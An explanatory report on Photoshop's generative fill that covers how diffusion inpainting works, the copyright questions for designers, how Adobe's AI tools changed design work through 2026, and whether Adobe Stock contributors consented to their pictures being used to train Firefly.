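# Generative fill in professional design software: copyright and the work of illustrators and designers

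## How generative fill works and which copyright rules it touches

Generative fill is an image-editing function that creates new content in a selected part of a picture, usually from a short text instruction called a prompt. Adobe introduced its version, Generative Fill, in 2023 in Photoshop, the standard image editor for designers and photo retouchers. Other software makers now offer similar functions. A designer can use generative fill to extend a sky so that a photograph fits a wider page, or to put a hat on a bareheaded model.

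Generative fill raises copyright questions about both its training and its output. The image model behind it learnt from pictures that other people made, and its output becomes part of pictures that a designer sells and may want to protect. How hard these questions are depends a good deal on what the software does with the pixels, so this section begins with how the function works.

### What the designer does

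According to *Edit images with Generative Fill*, a page of Adobe's Photoshop manual, the user selects an area, chooses an image model, types a prompt and presses Generate. Variations then appear in a side panel. The new content sits on its own layer, a transparent sheet above the original picture, so the designer can hide, trim or delete it without changing the original.

Photoshop can generate a fill without a prompt, matching the selection to its surroundings, according to Adobe's *How to use Generative Fill in Photoshop*. The user can also upload a reference picture to steer the result. The shape of the selection matters as well. Adobe's tutorial *Add to a scene with Generative Fill* recommends drawing the shape of a cowboy hat before asking for one, because a circle gives a worse hat. The designer therefore controls more than the wording of the prompt, which matters in deciding whether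 a person authored the result.

Generative fill needs an internet connection because the computing happens on Adobe's servers, as CreativePro, a publication for design professionals, points out. Adobe (2025) states in a security fact sheet for the business version of Firefly, its family of generative models, that the prompt and the masked picture go to the service, which may cache the masked content for up to 24 hours.

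Generative fill now offers outside models as well as Adobe's own Firefly models. Adobe's January announcement, *More control, Smarter results* (2026), lists Google's Nano Banana and FLUX Kontext from the German company Black Forest Labs among them. The line-up changes often. In April, Bali's *Firefly Image 3 Retirement* (2026) announced that an older Firefly model was being removed from generative fill and recommended the newer Firefly Fill & Expand.

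The choice of model also affects how much of the image to select. Firefly models work best when the user selects only the part to change, and they return three versions. The outside models follow editing instructions, work best with the entire image selected, and return one version, according to Capture's *Photoshop adds Nano Banana and Kontext Pro to Generative Fill*. A designer who selects the entire image sends all of it to the model, and the new layer may cover every pixel of the original.

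### Adding noise and taking it away

Generative fill usually relies on a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) gave the method the form on which much of the later work builds.

One half of it needs no learning at all. Take a finished picture, rescale its pixel values from the usual 0 to 255 so that they run from −1 to 1, and bury it in noise:

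x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · e

Here x_0 is the clean picture, e is random noise drawn separately for every pixel, and a_t, which Ho and colleagues write as an alpha with a bar, is the share of the signal left at step t. In their set-up, a_t falls from near 1 to near 0 over 1,000 steps. Halfway through, a_t is about 0.08, so the picture has a weight of 0.28 in the mixture and the noise has a weight of 0.96. At the last step, a_t is about 0.00004 and nothing recognisable remains.

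The other half is a neural network that learns to remove the noise. Training repeats one exercise a very large number of times: draw a picture from the collection, pick a step at random, mix in noise by the formula, have the network estimate the noise, and adjust the network to reduce its error. The trained network contains only adjusted numbers, not a folder of pictures, but it may still be able to reproduce some of the pictures it was trained on. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) warned that generative models can reveal their training data, though nobody yet fully understood how far this applied to image diffusion. The question later came up in court.

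To make a new picture, the program runs the process backwards. It begins with pure noise, obtains the network's noise estimate, and solves the formula for the clean picture:

estimated x_0 = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · estimated e) / √a_t

The first such estimate is a blur, so the program moves only a little way towards it, to a mixture with slightly less noise, and runs the network again. The prompt influences every step. Rombach and colleagues use a second network to turn the words into numbers, which feed into the layers of the first, so that the noise estimate depends on the text. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different picture on each run. This randomness produces Photoshop's variations and limits how much of the outcome a prompt can determine.

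### Two ways to respect a mask

Generative fill adds a constraint, since part of the picture has to survive. Engineers call the task inpainting. The software records the selection as a mask, a map with 1 for each pixel that may change and 0 for each that must stay. (Some authors swap the two values.)

Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022), in *RePaint*, showed that a diffusion model can do this without any training for the task. At every step the program prepares two versions of the picture. One is the model's output. The other is the original picture, which the program noises to the same level with the formula above. It then combines them, pixel by pixel:

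x = m × generated + (1 − m) × known

A strip of four pixels from a sky that darkens from left to right can show how this works. The designer keeps the first two pixels, with values of 204 and 153, which become 0.6 and 0.2 on the model's scale. The last two lie inside the selection. Suppose the next step raises a_t from 0.36 to 0.64. Real steps are usually much smaller, but these values have round square roots, so the weights on picture and noise are 0.6 and 0.8 before the step, and 0.8 and 0.6 after it. The other figures are invented.

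| | Pixel 1 (kept) | Pixel 2 (kept) | Pixel 3 (masked) | Pixel 4 (masked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask m | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Original value | 0.60 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Noisy strip before the step | 0.76 | −0.28 | 0.20 | −0.76 |
| Network's noise estimate | 0.35 | −0.35 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| Estimated clean pixel | 0.80 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| Generated, at the new noise level | 0.85 | −0.21 | 0.08 | −0.78 |
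| Known, with fresh noise | 0.66 | 0.40 | – | – |
| Combined strip | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.08 | −0.78 |

Follow pixel 3 down the table. Its noisy value is 0.20 and the network estimates the noise at 0.40, so the clean pixel comes out as (0.20 − 0.8 × 0.40) / 0.6 = −0.20. Mixing that with the same noise estimate at the new level gives 0.8 × (−0.20) + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.08. (Carrying the estimate over like this is a common shortcut called DDIM. The original recipe adds a little fresh noise each time.)

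The network's clean estimate for pixel 1 is 0.80, but the designer's pixel is 0.60. The error does no harm because the mask is 0 there, so the program drops the generated value and mixes the true 0.60 with fresh noise of 0.30 instead: 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.66. The combined strip goes into the next step, where the network again has the real sky beside the part it is filling in. Its clean estimates for the two masked pixels, −0.20 and −0.60, equal 102 and 51 on the ordinary scale, so the sky continues to darken. Once the noise is gone, the kept pixels are back at 204 and 153.

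In this simple form, the method can produce fills that don't fit the rest of the image. In an example from Lugmayr and colleagues, the model filled a hole in a picture of a dog with fur that matched the coat but made no sense as part of the animal. They attribute the problem to two causes. Noise is added to the known pixels at each step without regard to the generated part, and the model can make only smaller and smaller changes as the process goes on. Their remedy is to add noise again to go back some steps, then repeat those steps so that the model can better match the two parts. The benefit levels off at about ten repeats, which require roughly ten times the computing.

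Re-insertion is still in use. *RePaint* is now dated, but *Accelerated Likelihood Maximization for Diffusion-based Versatile Content Generation* (2026) starts from the same blend of known and generated pixels and adds a correction to the generated part. *InverFill* (2026), from Qualcomm's AI research group, addresses newer models that need only a few steps and so have little time to harmonise the fill with its background. Used naively, these models leave visible mismatches between the two. InverFill works information from the masked picture into the starting noise, which can take as little as 0.06 seconds on a data-centre chip.

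The alternative is to train a model specifically to fill gaps in images. Rombach and colleagues did this by adding the known content to the network's input, so that every noise estimate takes the surroundings into account. The public inpainting version of Stable Diffusion, a model that grew out of this work, also takes the mask as input. The training needs no special pictures. *Inpainting is All You Need* (2025), a paper on medical scans, describes a procedure that blanks out a random part of each training image, gives the network the blanked image together with the noisy one, and penalises wrong estimates of the noise.

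Rombach and colleagues also moved diffusion into a compressed space. For inpainting, an encoder shrinks a picture of 256 by 256 pixels to a grid of 64 by 64, diffusion runs on that grid, which holds a sixteenth as many numbers, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. In tests with human subjects, people preferred the new model's filled pictures to those of LaMa, a specialised inpainting model, 68 per cent of the time. When a filled picture was shown with the real photograph, people picked the filled one 21 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean they couldn't tell the two apart.

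Because of this compression, however, the decoder doesn't reproduce fine detail exactly, and Rombach and colleagues concede that this can be a problem where pixel accuracy matters. An editor that puts only the selected area on a new layer avoids most of the problem, since the untouched original shows everywhere else.

### What Adobe has and has not published

Adobe has published a fair amount about Generative Fill but little about the model at its core. The manual explains the controls, and the fact sheet describes the path the data takes. Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which the EU's AI Act requires, covers the training images for one model, Firefly Image Model 5. In it, Adobe reports using more than a billion images from commercial licences, openly licensed datasets, public-domain collections and its own image generators, and says it used no data from its users.

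The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin graded this summary B+ for usefulness and C+ for transparency in *Adobe Firefly* (2026). The part on private data sources did worst, with about 17 out of 100 for transparency. A photographer who licenses pictures through a stock library would look at that part first.

None of these Adobe documents describes the network's design, the number of steps or how the model takes in the mask. The training summary also covers Image Model 5, while Adobe now recommends Fill & Expand for filling. *TurboFill* (2025), a research paper with Adobe co-authors, attaches an inpainting component to a fast text-to-image model and needs only four steps, but it is not evidence of what Photoshop runs. The best guess is that Firefly uses a diffusion model trained for masks.

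### The tools on either side

Photoshop had Content-Aware Fill long before Generative Fill, and Adobe's manual still lists it as a separate function. It samples pixels from elsewhere in the same picture and arranges them to fill a gap. This works well on grass or plaster and badly where the picture holds nothing suitable to copy. In CreativePro's example of removing ceiling lights from a photograph, Content-Aware Fill runs short of source material, while Generative Fill makes up new ceiling. Because Content-Aware Fill uses only the user's own file, it does not raise the legal question of whose pictures were used to train it.

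Text-to-image generators, on the other side, make a whole picture from text. In the blending formula, m is 1 everywhere for these generators, so there is no known part to keep. Generative fill lies between the two, at a point that depends on how much of the image the user selects. A designer who removes a lamp post keeps nearly all of the photograph, while one who selects the whole canvas is in effect using a text-to-image generator inside Photoshop.

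### The copyright terms

Under US law, the author of a work is the person who created it, or the employer if an employee made it as part of the job. Copyright begins when an original work exists in some fixed form. To be original, a work must be created independently and show at least a small amount of creativity. The author must also be human, and the US Copyright Office applied this rule when it refused to register a picture that Jason Allen had generated with AI prompts.

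Infringement means doing something without permission that the law reserves to the copyright owner, such as copying the work, adapting it or distributing copies. It does not require bad intent. With generative fill, infringement may occur during training or in the output. Developers copy pictures onto their machines to train the model, whatever it later produces. A fill may also reproduce part of a protected picture, and the designer who publishes it can then be liable along with the supplier.

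The central test for whether a generated fill infringes an existing work is substantial similarity, meaning whether the fill takes enough of the work's protected expression. American courts differ on the details of this test. The claimant must also show copying, often by proving that the other side had access to the work. Copyright covers expression but not ideas or an artist's general style, so a fill that resembles an illustrator's style without copying any of their pictures will usually not infringe. Much of the argument is therefore about training the model on existing work.

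Copyright exists without registration, but the owner of a US work generally has to register it with the US Copyright Office before suing. Early registration also makes the owner eligible for lawyers' fees and statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss and which can reach $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. If the Office refuses to register the generated part of a picture, that part is hard to protect from copying in practice.

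Fair use is the US defence that allows some copying without permission. Courts decide case by case, weighing the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the original. Developers who trained models on web pictures without a licence rely heavily on this defence.

EU law has a list of specific exceptions rather than such a general defence. A 2019 directive added two for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works in bulk. The first lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access, and rightholders cannot override it by contract. The second is open to anyone with lawful access, including companies, unless the rightholder has expressly reserved the right, which for online material means a machine-readable notice. This is in effect an opt-out,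 so illustrators who have never heard of it will not have used it. Adobe states that it did not rely on the second exception for Firefly Image Model 5.

The cases in the following sections raise three questions. The first is who consented to training, and on what terms. Developers obtained some training pictures through a stock library's contract and scraped others from the web. The second is who owns the result when a file contains both a designer's pixels and a model's. The third is who gains or loses income once a client can fill in a background without hiring anyone. Copyright law addresses this question mainly through the market factor in fair use.

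## Photoshop from 2023 to 2027 and the change in designers' work

In May 2023, Generative Fill was a single new function in Photoshop. By November 2026, Adobe had built image generation into the tools for cropping, lighting and enlarging pictures and for removing objects from them. A user could also type a request and let the program choose the tool. Each addition automated some manual work, and several also automated decisions that users had previously made themselves.

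### How generation spread through the program

Adobe released Generative Fill as a public beta, and Generative Expand followed in July 2023. The newer function works through the crop tool, as PetaPixel's *Adobe's New Generative Expand Can Change a Photo's Aspect Ratio* (2023) explained. The user drags the frame past the edge of the picture and the model fills the new area, which amounts to using Generative Fill with a mask over everything outside the photograph. More than two-thirds of Photoshop users used it in 2025, according to Design Milk, an online design magazine. Those users include hobbyists, so the share among professionals could differ.

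Adobe's release notes and announcements give the main steps after that:

| Date | Version | What Adobe added |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 27.0 | Outside models in Generative Fill; Harmonize, which matches a pasted object to the light and colour of its scene |
| April 2026 | 27.6 | Rotation of flat objects as if they were solid; a Remove tool that finds wires and passers-by itself |
| May 2026 | 27.7 | A Remove tool that can run on the user's own computer |
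| June 2026 | Public beta | AI Assistant, which carries out edits from a typed request |
| August 2026 | 27.10 | Prompt to edit; AI Assisted Editor (beta) |
| November 2026 | 28.0 | Relight; Generative Restyle; Generative Recompose; removal of an object together with its shadow and reflection |

Adobe sells version 28.0 as Photoshop 2027. Editing by prompt arrived slightly earlier, in August. According to Thacker's *Adobe releases Photoshop 27.10* (2026), the user writes what should change, and Photoshop picks a tool. This covers generative edits, such as changing a character's pose, and ordinary ones, such as raising the contrast. The user can limit an edit with a mask when working with Adobe's Firefly Image Model 5, or draw arrows and rough shapes on the picture when working with Google's Gemini models.

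The AI Assisted Editor is a simplified alternative to Photoshop's normal mode, which Adobe now calls the Pro Editor. Thacker found that Photoshop flattens a layered document into a single image when the user enters the AI Assisted Editor, then adds the edit as a new layer when the user returns to the Pro Editor. Photoshop keeps the original layers, but because the edit comes back as a single layer, the designer may find it hard to move one generated object, such as a chair, afterwards.

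Relight and Generative Restyle give users back some control over an edit after they make it. Relight lets the user place up to three virtual lights in a photograph, drag them around, and set their colour and strength. Generative Restyle puts the result of a prompt on a layer with a slider, so the user can apply only part of the effect. Both remain adjustable after other edits, according to Creative Bloq's *Adobe unveils Photoshop 2027 with a host of new AI features*.

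Adobe's Creative Agent takes one request and carries out a series of edits across several Adobe programs. Adobe announced it on 15 April 2026, together with the Firefly AI Assistant through which people use it, although press coverage of the company's MAX conference on 10 November presented it as new. According to Adobe, the November additions let users read and amend the agent's plan before it starts, and choose the image model or let the agent choose. A preview version lets agents continue with recurring jobs while the user is away. Ian Dean wrote in Creative Bloq's *Adobe Max 2026* that how much control users keep is "the big question".

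The assistant is still available only in the beta edition of desktop Photoshop. Adobe has also previewed a connection that will let other companies' agents work inside Photoshop files through MCP, a common standard for linking AI agents to other software. The layers stay editable, so a designer can correct the work by hand at any point.

### One banner, by hand and by model

A hypothetical job can show what these functions take over. An online shop has an upright photograph of a bottle of olive oil on a wooden table in front of a plaster wall, and wants a wide banner with room for a slogan. The photograph measures 2,400 by 3,000 pixels, the bottle is 2,000 pixels tall, and the banner measures 3,000 by 1,000. To fit the whole bottle with some space around it, the designer scales the photograph to 40 per cent. The bottle is then 800 pixels tall and the photograph 960 wide, so the designer has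 to fill the other 2,040 pixels of the banner's width, or 68 per cent, with something else.

By hand, the job takes roughly ten steps:

1. Set up the banner and place the scaled photograph in it.
2. Move the bottle to the right, to leave space for the slogan.
3. Cut out the bottle, so that later work can't damage it.
4. Extend the wall by copying patches of plaster.
5. Extend the table by copying wood grain.
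6. Break up visible repeats with the clone stamp, a brush that copies pixels from one spot to another.
7. Carry the fall of light across the new wall.
8. Continue the bottle's shadow where the old frame cut it off.
9. Match the grain and sharpness of the new parts to the old.
10. Set the slogan and check everything at full size.

Content-Aware Fill, the older function that rearranges existing pixels, can help with steps 4 and 5, but its use here is limited because the photograph contains less wall and table than the banner needs. Fstoppers' *How to Master Photoshop Generative Expand to Rescue Tight Compositions* describes a video by the Photoshop teacher Aaron Nace, who advises against using Content-Aware Fill to turn a vertical portrait into a horizontal picture.

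Extending an image with Generative Expand and adding a slogan takes about six steps. Creative Bloq's *How to use Photoshop's Generative Expand tool* covers the first four, in which the designer chooses the crop tool and switches it to Generative Expand, sets the proportions, drags the frame to its new size, and picks one of three results. The fifth step is to repair small flaws in the generated part, for which Photoshop Essentials' *How to use Generative Fill in Photoshop to extend an image* uses the Remove tool. The sixth is to set the slogan and check the whole design.

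Instead of steps 3 to 9 of the manual version, the designer now generates results, picks one and repairs it. The replaced steps take a retoucher's skill and probably most of the time. How much this saves depends on the picture. A plain wall may come out well at the first attempt, but planks receding in perspective may need several, and each attempt uses some of the generative credits in the designer's subscription.

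Photoshop 2027 can shorten the job again. Generative Recompose repositions the subject and adapts the background to fit new dimensions, so the designer mainly sets the size and judges the result. Creative Bloq lists the function as a beta, whereas Adobe's notes list it under version 28.0. Designers could also ask the AI Assistant to do the resizing in one sentence, since Adobe gives "resizing assets for every platform" as an example of its work in Photoshop.

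| Decision | By hand | Generative Expand | Generative Recompose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and shape of the banner | Designer | Designer | Designer |
| Where the bottle stands | Designer | Designer | Model |
| What fills the empty 68 per cent | Designer | Model offers three versions, designer picks | Model |
| Light and shadow in the new part | Designer | Model | Model |
| Whether the result is good enough | Designer | Designer | Designer |

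The designer can change any of these by trying again or painting over the result, but correcting a composition is a different activity from composing one. A designer working by hand who wanted a bowl of olives on the left would have to photograph one, or buy or commission a picture. With Generative Fill, the designer types "bowl of olives". With Recompose, the designer may never consider what belongs on the left, because the banner already looks finished.

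Generative Expand does not change the bottle's pixels, so the label stays accurate. After a Recompose or a prompt that edits the entire image, a careful designer would compare the label with the original, and Photoshop 2027's before-and-after view helps with this. The 68 per cent also matters for ownership, because US copyright covers only what a person made.

Campaigns also need the same picture in several shapes, which the randomness of diffusion models makes difficult. In *Generative fill at different sizings*, Todd_Morgan (2025) asked on Adobe's forum how to carry a fill from a wide format to a tall one. Srishti Bali recommended resizing or expanding the finished picture rather than generating a new one. A designer would also have to adapt a hand-painted background, but could keep the same background across formats.

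### What studies of practice have found

In the banner job, the designer's work shifts from making to choosing and checking. In *From Producing to Validating*, Nakul Rajpal of Northeastern University (2026) argues that this shift is general among freelancers and harms them. Freelancers build their skills mainly through paid work, because no employer trains them. When a client generates a first version and hires a freelancer to correct it, the freelancer spends the time repairing errors and gradually loses the skill of making the thing from scratch. Clients pay less for correction because it looks easy, even though finding a fault in a plausible result can take more care than producing one. Rajpal expects better models to need less correction, which could leave the freelancer with neither the old craft nor a new one.

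There is little evidence for this in design. Rajpal's paper states a position and draws on an interview study that is still under way. Its two worked cases are software and translation, where correcting machine drafts became a separate trade before generative AI. If clients mostly value composition and judgement, an experienced designer seems to lose little by no longer cloning wood grain. A beginner may lose more, since painting light and perspective may be how they learn to notice when these are wrong. Illustrators and designers told Cowan (2026), in *Creatives get honest about AI a week on from Adobe MAX*, that they worry juniors will have no way to advance.

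Checking AI output is also a burden for freelancers who use it to learn new skills. In *Upskilling with Generative AI*, Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 71 freelancers and interviewed 20 of them. The freelancers used generative AI to plan their learning and try things out, but did not rely on it as their main teacher, partly because they had to verify what it told them. Many were learning whatever would keep them employable in the short run. They also had trouble proving to clients that they had the skills they learned with AI. Only five of the 71 worked mainly in design or other creative fields, so the study is weak evidence about people who use Photoshop all day.

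Loss of control came up more directly in *Co-Designing Collaborative Generative AI Tools for Freelancers* (Imteyaz, Muller and colleagues, 2026), which asked 27 freelancers to help design better tools. They included developers, designers, writers, project managers and virtual assistants. They met in groups of four or five in seven Zoom sessions in April and May 2024, and continued over Slack until August. After a short lesson on ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E, they criticised existing tools, imagined better ones and planned how to get there.

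A central fear among the freelancers was that AI tools would reproduce their work without attribution, which they thought would damage their control over what they make and their professional identity. They also found the output generic and expected that people who relied on it would think less critically in a group. They asked instead for "auxiliary AI", which supports work that people direct and leaves room for some productive disagreement between collaborators.

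Designers worry about attribution because their published pictures may be in a model's training data and because a collaborator can feed their unfinished layers into a tool. But the sessions can't show how common this fear is or how often it comes true. The researchers asked each group to criticise existing tools before imagining new ones, and they interpreted the results through the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, who held that modern technology puts efficiency before other human purposes. Complaints about efficiency were therefore likely. The sessions also dealt with teamwork tools rather than Photoshop, and took place two years before Adobe's agent.

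Another concern is that generated options may be too similar. *Adobe's Eric Snowden on How AI Is Changing the Way Designers Work* (Deseo, 2026) describes research led by Saeema Ahmed-Kristensen of the University of Exeter, in which ChatGPT produced many ideas for design tasks, but the ideas tended to cluster around similar concepts. If image models behave similarly, three variations give a designer less choice than three distinct ideas would. But a language model's ideas are only a loose guide to an image model's fills.

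None of these researchers watched retouchers or illustrators at work in Photoshop, and none timed the same job with and without its generative tools. Interviews are good for learning what people notice and fear, but poor at separating the effect of a tool from that of, say, a bad year for commissions. Volunteers in small samples may also hold stronger views than their colleagues. In a better test, two groups of retouchers would complete the same ten briefs, with only one group allowed the generative tools. Researchers would time both groups, and art directors would judge the results without knowing which group produced them. Repeating the briefs a year later, with the tools off for everyone, would show whether anyone's hand skills had declined.

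Adobe's survey of more than 16,000 creators, which the company cited in June 2026, found that 75 per cent describe creative AI as integrated or essential to how they work, and 85 per cent think the final creative decision should always remain theirs. In November Adobe reported that 78 per cent say creative AI has accelerated the growth of their business or following. Adobe sells these tools, and "creators" includes people who measure success in followers, so the figures can't be taken to represent professional designers. The 85 per cent figure also reflects a preference, and it doesn't show how many of the smaller decisions before the final one people are willing to give up.

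### Assistance or replacement

Adobe says its tools help creative people and don't replace them. Deepa Subramaniam, who heads product marketing for Adobe's Creative Cloud subscription package, told Foley in *From Firefly to Graph, how Adobe thinks creatives will use AI* that "AI is meant to enhance your workflow, not replace you". Fear (2026) observed in *It's not meant to replace your creativity* that this pitch has stayed the same for two years while the tools have changed.

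Adobe's best examples of AI in design work involve no generated pictures. Eric Snowden, its head of design, described to Deseo an agent that lays out images on a grid or checks brand colours while the designer works elsewhere in the document. "You can use AI without ever generating anything," Snowden said. In another example, the agent checks whether the images in a layout are ready for print. Deseo, who remembered combing through files at the end of projects, could see how that would help on a deadline. Such a check seems to take no creative decisions away from anyone.

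Other users object to how prominent the AI tools are. On Instagram and Threads, Deseo saw people ready to leave Adobe because AI was appearing in all its programs. Photoshop 2027 still has the normal editor, and users can return to it at any time. However, Adobe's August release notes list a fix for a fault that switched Photoshop to the AI-assisted mode before the user had confirmed.

The other complaint is about quality. Relight divided users even before its general release, and Foley (2026), in *Photoshop's controversial new AI tool is dividing opinion*, asked whether it improves retouching or turns people into video game characters. Social media posts come from people with strong feelings, so they can't show how many users agree. The complaints are also compatible with heavy use, since a designer may resent the AI tools and still use them to meet a deadline.

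Cowan, who has followed Adobe's yearly preview of experimental tools for more than a decade, found the audience quieter in 2026 than it used to be, though this is one person's impression of one event. Rinse Repeat was among the projects that did get cheers. It copies an edit from one part of an image to other parts and keeps everything editable, so it repeats a decision the designer has already made. Generative Recompose, by contrast, determines where the product goes in the picture, which many designers would consider their job.

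## Adobe Firefly and the Adobe Stock contributors whose pictures trained it

Adobe trained the Firefly models behind Generative Fill partly on pictures from Adobe Stock, its online marketplace for photographs, illustrations and video. Photographers and illustrators who sell there, known as contributors, earn a share of the price whenever a customer licenses their work. Adobe used their pictures under contract terms that are years older than Firefly. It has paid contributors a yearly bonus since 2023, but they can't opt out of training and keep selling on Adobe Stock.

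### What Adobe says it trained on

In its FAQ for contributors, Adobe (2026) says the first commercial Firefly model, released in September 2023, learnt from pictures in Adobe Stock, from works under open licences and from works that had fallen out of copyright. On a page about its approach to generative AI, Adobe says it does not mine the web and trains only on content for which it has rights or permission.

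According to PetaPixel's *Adobe's Terms of Use Controversy Provided an Opportunity to Improve* (2024), Adobe says it does not train generative models on customers' files unless the customers have submitted them to Adobe Stock. Under that policy, Adobe can train on the copy of a drawing that an illustrator submits to Adobe Stock, but not on the copy in the illustrator's Photoshop project.

In its EU training summary for Firefly Image Model 5, Adobe (2025) is more specific about the free sources than about the licensed ones. It names OpenImages v7, a large public collection of permissively licensed images with annotations. It also names the photo-sharing site Flickr, one of the sites it searched between March 2023 and May 2024 for pictures in the public domain or under CC0, a notice that owners use to give up their rights.

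The EU's form requires companies to state only whether they have commercial agreements for licensed pictures, and Adobe answered yes. Adobe also reported private datasets from other third parties but named none of them. The summary doesn't name Adobe Stock, so contributors can't work out what share of the more than one billion images came from the marketplace. AIAL, the Dublin group that graded the summary, gave the part on private sources 0 out of 100 for clarity and 9 for completeness.

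### A contract older than Firefly

Adobe's permission to train on contributors' work rests on the phrase "developing new features and services" in the Adobe Stock Contributor Agreement. The July 2016 version gave Adobe a licence to use, reproduce, distribute, index and modify each work for a list of purposes that included this one (Adobe, 2016). Most of the others are narrower and concern running a stock image business, such as operating the website, marketing the work to customers and protecting it from misuse.

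The licence is non-exclusive, so contributors may sell the same picture elsewhere. It is also perpetual and royalty-free, which means Adobe owes no fee for the listed uses. It covers keywords and captions as well as pictures, because the contract defines a "work" to include them. An image model needs such text paired with its training pictures to learn what a prompt refers to.

Adobe kept the phrase about new features and services when it rewrote the agreement (Adobe, 2018) and in the version of 18 June 2024 (Adobe, 2024). The 2024 text does not mention AI or training, although Firefly had been public for 15 months by then. (Residents of Germany have separate terms.) Adobe may have thought the old wording was sufficient. Explicit wording could also have led people to ask why it was missing before.

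Mat Hayward of the Adobe Stock team wrote in *Announcing bonus payment for Adobe Firefly training* (Hayward, 2023), which announced the first bonus, that the training was "covered by our contributor agreement", although Firefly would not exist without the contributors. Adobe repeats in the FAQ that the existing terms permit it to create and train Firefly models.

### Whether contributors consented

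Adobe presents Firefly as a model built on respect for creators' rights, which implies that contributors agreed to the training in some fuller sense than having signed a form. An argument for that conclusion needs four premises:

1. Contributors granted Adobe a licence.
2. The words of the licence cover training.
3. Contributors could have foreseen training when they granted it.
4. Contributors could refuse.

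Adobe needs only the first two to answer a copyright claim. The others bear on whether this was consent as people ordinarily understand it.

The licence from contributors is hard to dispute, since the agreement governs every upload. It is probably weakest for people who joined Fotolia, the stock library that Adobe bought in 2015 for $800 million, according to RedShark News' *Adobe Stock at 10* (2025). They had signed up with another company, and Adobe's 2016 agreement extended to work submitted before it took effect. A photographer who uploaded to Fotolia in 2012 and then forgot about the account agreed to Adobe's terms, at best, by doing nothing. Some pictures are also uploaded by people who don't own them. Contributors promise that they hold the rights and must cover Adobe's losses if they don't, but that promise can't create a licence from the real owner.

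It is less clear whether the words cover training. Firefly is a new service in any ordinary sense, training requires copying, and the licence allows reproduction. But a court might read "new features and services" in light of the purposes listed around it, and take it to mean things like better search or a preview tool. The 2016 text slightly supports this narrower reading, because it placed the clause under the heading "License We Need to Promote Your Work" and granted the licence for the "sole purposes" listed. Adobe later dropped "sole" and moved the clause to a section headed "Licenses for Adobe". No version limits the phrase to the marketplace, though, so Adobe probably has the stronger argument.

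Whether contributors could have foreseen Firefly depends on when they uploaded their pictures. Ho and colleagues published their diffusion paper in 2020, so someone who accepted the terms in 2016 could hardly have expected a program that makes new pictures on request. Some contributors read the clause. One quoted it in December 2021 in the Adobe forum thread *What does Adobe Stock do with the work of a contributor*, but the thread was about what happens to the pictures of someone who leaves. Anyone who has uploaded since Adobe unveiled Firefly in March 2023 could have known that their pictures might be used to train it.

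A defender of Adobe can rightly reply that people write broad licences to cover uses nobody has thought of yet. Few contributors would have objected if Adobe had used their pictures to improve its search engine, which helps to sell them. But Firefly can replace the sale, since a designer who can type "bowl of olives" has no reason to buy a photograph of one. A contributor in 2016 seems to have accepted the risk of unknown features, but it is much less clear that they accepted the risk of a competitor made from their own work. The first bonus counted every image a contributor had ever had approved, which suggests that the first commercial model drew heavily on these older pictures.

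Adobe Stock contributors have little ability to refuse the use of their pictures for training. According to its FAQ, Adobe does not currently offer an opt-out for Adobe Stock content. An Adobe employee gave a contributor the same answer on the forum in September 2024, and the contributor replied that they would move to Shutterstock, a rival library. When another contributor raised the matter in *Contributors cannot opt out of AI/ML training* (2025), a forum volunteer answered that people can opt out by deleting their files.

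Under the 2024 agreement, contributors must give 90 days' written notice to remove more than 100 files or 10 per cent of their files, whichever is greater, in any 90 days. Someone with 4,200 files could remove 420 at once but would have to wait three months to remove the rest. Contributors also lose the income from selling any files they remove. Removing a picture does not undo its effect on models already trained on it, or end licences that Adobe held before the removal. The same part of the contract otherwise limits Adobe to archival and reference use after the agreement ends, so it is unclear whether Adobe could train a new model on a deleted picture.

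Under EU law, companies that scrape the web under the exception for commercial text and data mining must respect rightsholders' opt-outs. This doesn't help Adobe Stock contributors, because Adobe relies on its licence instead of the exception and offers no opt-out.

Adobe faces no obvious technical obstacle to offering contributors an opt-out from training future models. It already records whose files it considered for training so that it can calculate the bonus, and it could identify and leave out the files of people who object in the same way. Adobe more likely doesn't offer an opt-out because it would lose training pictures, perhaps many, and weaken its position that it never needed to ask contributors' permission.

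Adobe seems to have had legal permission to train Firefly on pictures uploaded before March 2023, but not the consent of the people who made them. The agreement of contributors who have uploaded pictures since then is closer to ordinary acceptance of a marketplace's terms, because a seller who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere.

### The September bonus

Adobe has paid the Firefly Contributor bonus four times. The way it counts has changed over the years:

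| Payment date | Work counted | Period for counting licences sold |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September 2023 | All images ever approved | 3 June 2022 to 2 June 2023 |
| 17 September 2024 | Photos, vectors and illustrations approved from 3 June 2023 to 2 June 2024; all videos ever approved | 3 June 2023 to 2 June 2024 |
| 17 September 2025 | Photos, videos, vectors, illustrations and AI-generated content considered for training from 3 June 2024 to 2 June 2025 | The same 12 months |
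| 17 September 2026 | The same kinds of content, considered for training from 3 June 2025 to 2 June 2026 | The same 12 months |

The size of a contributor's bonus depends on how many of their files Adobe counts and how many licences those files sold. Hayward wrote that the 2023 bonus gave more weight to licences. Adobe's FAQ doesn't give the weights or the size of the total fund, so contributors can't check their own figure. They also can't demand a bonus, because it is at Adobe's discretion and the contributor agreement entitles them to money only for licence sales.

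Basing the bonus on licence counts produces odd results if the aim is to pay for training. A picture that never sells may teach the model as much about olive bowls as one that sells every week, but the one that sells raises the bonus more. Adobe may use sales because it already has the figures, and nobody has a simple way to measure how much one picture among a billion contributed.

Hayward said in 2023 that Adobe planned to base later bonuses on newly approved images and the licences they generate each year. Under that plan, a photograph from 2015 would count only towards the 2023 bonus, even if Adobe has used it in every model since. The wording of the 2025 and 2026 bonuses, "considered for training", might make older files eligible again, but the FAQ is unclear on this.

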